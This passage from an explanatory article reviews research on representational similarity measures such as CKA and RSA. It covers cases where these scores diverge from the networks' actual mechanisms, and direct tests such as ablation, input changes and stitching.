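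Suppose the task is to output 9u₁ and u₂. Network A has hidden columns 3u₁ and u₂, with output weights of 3 and 1. Network B has hidden columns u₁ and 3u₂, and produces the same outputs with weights of 9 and 1/3. The CKA between them is only 18/82, or 0.22. The sum ‖H‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F is 20 for A and about 91 for B. Network A has the minimum representation-norm solution, and B is much more sensitive to weight noise.

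Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random through the set of solutions while holding the function fixed. RSA scores that involved least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. Linear regression scores depended more on the kind of solution than on the function. Least-squares solutions could predict other networks well, even those that computed a different function, because their hidden layers also contained input directions that the task did not need.

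The exact results apply only to linear networks with two layers of weights, but simulations suggest that other networks have similar freedom in their internal representations. In a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, the researchers rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also expanded networks without changing their function, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on later layers. Most of these expansions made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

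A high score between two trained networks may reflect a shared pressure towards small weights, such as weight decay, or towards robustness, as well as a shared task. This could explain why ordinary training often produces similar representations even though the task alone doesn't require them.

### The same readable content in differently organized neurons

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the information that can be decoded from a layer and how that information is distributed across its neurons. It treats each neuron as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, whereas most similarity measures treat each input as a point. The neurons may form separate clusters, as different types of cell do in the retina, or a continuous cloud, as in the primary visual cortex of mice.

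They trained small convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a loss that pulled neurons with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. This produced clusters of specialists while accuracy stayed at about 98%. With 20 random seeds for each kind, they compared both with ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
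|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organization of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three rows show no significant difference. The last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud of points can be matched to those within another. The networks also worked differently. In the clustered ones, neurons that preferred the same digit had stronger connections with each other, and the sets of neurons that contributed to different digits overlapped less.

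This result follows partly from the measures' invariances. CKA and Procrustes distance do not change under rotation, which can turn specialized neurons into mixed ones. None of the conventional metrics in the study compares individual neurons, so a stricter measure that does, such as soft matching, might have detected the clusters.

The measures were somewhat sensitive, however. As the researchers strengthened the clustering loss, CKA with the baseline fell from 0.998 to 0.982 at the strength used in the table, and to 0.936 at five times that strength. The drop to 0.982 was too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between seeds.

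A high score can also depend on very few neurons. Bertram and colleagues compared samples of neurons with the full population in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Well-chosen samples of 5% of the neurons were enough to bring most scores close to their maximum, and for RSA and CKA, even random samples came close. Such a score is therefore weak evidence of what the other 95% do.

The evidence for different mechanisms is suggestive but incomplete. The extra loss changed both the neurons' connections and the sharpness of their responses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of clustering. The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients and activations but didn't remove neurons to check the estimates. On average, the clustered networks were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images, but the difference was not significant at any single level of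 blur.

### Shared dynamics with low scores

Conversely, networks can solve a task in the same way and still receive low scores. The recurrent networks studied by Maheswaranathan and colleagues seem to be an example. SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groups. To compare how the networks worked, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in as long as its input doesn't change.

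In the task of storing three bits, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits. Between them lay unstable fixed points that steered the network from one memory to another. The researchers turned this structure into a graph:

1. Represent each fixed point as a node.
2. Start the network 100 times from states close to that fixed point, and record where it ends up.
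3. Draw a link to each destination, weighted by how often the network reached it.
4. Compare the tables of link weights from different networks.

By this comparison, all the architectures had very similar solutions. A similarity score can be low even when solutions are similar. In a simplified case, one network places the eight memories at the corners of a cube, and another places them at the corners of a box ten times as long as it is wide and high. The transitions can be identical, but the CKA between the two sets of memories is only 0.59.

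In a second task, the networks had to produce a wave at a requested frequency. They generally had one fixed point for each frequency, and their activity oscillated around it at about the right rate. In a third task, they added up one noisy signal while ignoring another. All the architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but the arrangement of these points still differed by activation function. Gated networks, which learn when to update their memory, also spread the calculation over more dimensions than simpler networks did.

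Some of the agreement follows from the tasks. Any network that holds three bits for a long time needs eight lasting states, so the unstable points and the transitions are stronger evidence of a common solution than those states. The graph comparison also required equal numbers of fixed points, and the researchers excluded the less than 10% of networks whose number differed from the most common one.

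Whether these networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description. Their states and transitions are similar, but their update equations differ, and researchers studying individual gates would find different steps. Anyone claiming a shared mechanism therefore has to specify which steps they mean.

### Do hard tasks force networks to align?

*Contravariance Theory* gives the strongest theoretical reply to these doubts. It formalizes Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's 2024 proposal that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it with a network of a given size, so the solutions should be more alike. On this view, separately trained networks, or networks and brains, should have similar representations when both solve a hard problem efficiently.

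Its theorem on matching neurons relies on the bend in ReLU, where a neuron's output changes slope as its input crosses zero. Suppose the inputs to the ReLU neurons in two networks match up to an invertible linear map and a shift, in one layer and in the next. A bend that affects the next layer of one network must then appear in the other, because the linear map can't straighten it. Each bend belongs to a particular neuron, so the neurons must match too. A similar argument works for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

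A second theorem assumes only that the networks match at their last layer, and works backwards. If they match at one layer, they must also match at the layer before it, and so on towards the input. This conclusion needs several conditions:

- In each layer, no neuron is redundant, so that the layer's contributions to the next one can be separated.
- The weights do not belong to an exceptional set in which different hidden layers produce the same result. This set has zero volume among all possible weights.
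- If the match at the last layer is only approximate, small differences must not grow too much on the way back.

The paper does not establish whether trained networks meet these conditions. Training does not choose weights uniformly from all possibilities, so it could in principle favour the exceptional set, although the paper gives no immediate reason to expect this. The paper argues that real tasks probably require a substantial share of a layer's neurons, because larger models keep improving. This evidence is indirect, and the paper proposes measuring the share by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones.

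Even under exact alignment, the theory does not guarantee a high raw score. It gives a case with two kinds of neurons whose centred activations are uncorrelated and of equal length. One network has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. The copies share the original's outgoing weight, so both networks compute the same function. Their linear CKA is

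2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100, and it approaches zero as M grows. Linear regression still predicts each network perfectly from the other. Counting each distinct neuron once, at a standard scale, brings CKA back to 1. *Contravariance Theory* recommends such corrections and predicts that, among networks that do a hard task well, regression should track behaviour better than raw CKA or RSA. Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but their collection included untrained networks, so it did not test this prediction.

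The theory is compatible with the pixel experiments because a single pixel that reveals the class makes the task easy, and the theorems guarantee little alignment of neurons on easy tasks. According to the paper, a CKA score from a finite probe set also establishes agreement only on those inputs, unless they are enough to determine the networks' responses throughout the task. Near-perfect scores at every layer, over all relevant inputs, would be good evidence that two networks carry out the same steps from layer to layer, but most studies report a score below 1 from a small sample of inputs.

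### Testing the mechanism directly

Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of some information only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing the activity changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. Similarity scores relate to decoding, so the effect on behaviour needs separate evidence.

Ablation provides such evidence by removing a neuron or a direction and recording how the output changes. To compare two networks, a researcher removes the same feature from both and checks whether they make the same errors on the same inputs. In the difference network, removing either hidden neuron causes an error on either (0, 1) or (1, 0), but not both. In the counting network, removing the second neuron changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. These errors show that the networks work differently, even though their outputs matched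 before ablation.

Changing the inputs is often easier. Dujmović and colleagues tested every network on images with and without the pixel, and could detect the shortcut from accuracy alone. They also recommend building RDMs from explicit hypotheses, such as one based only on image brightness, and testing which best fits the observed distances. This lets researchers compare specific explanations, whereas a match between two complex systems doesn't show which feature caused it.

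Stitching, the layer-swapping test that Almudévar and Ortega used, can show that the activations contain what the later layers need, but not that the earlier layers computed them in the same way. The two XOR networks have identical outputs, so any later layer would work equally well with either. The result of stitching also depends on the test inputs. Activations from a shortcut network would probably work in an ordinary network on images with the pixel and fail on images without it.

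The most direct way to check similarity scores is to compute them for systems whose mechanisms researchers already know. Bertram and colleagues cite model-recovery experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025), in which the model that scored highest with a linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data. Bertram and colleagues' own measure, which describes how neurons are organized, still needs a comparable test against known differences between circuits.
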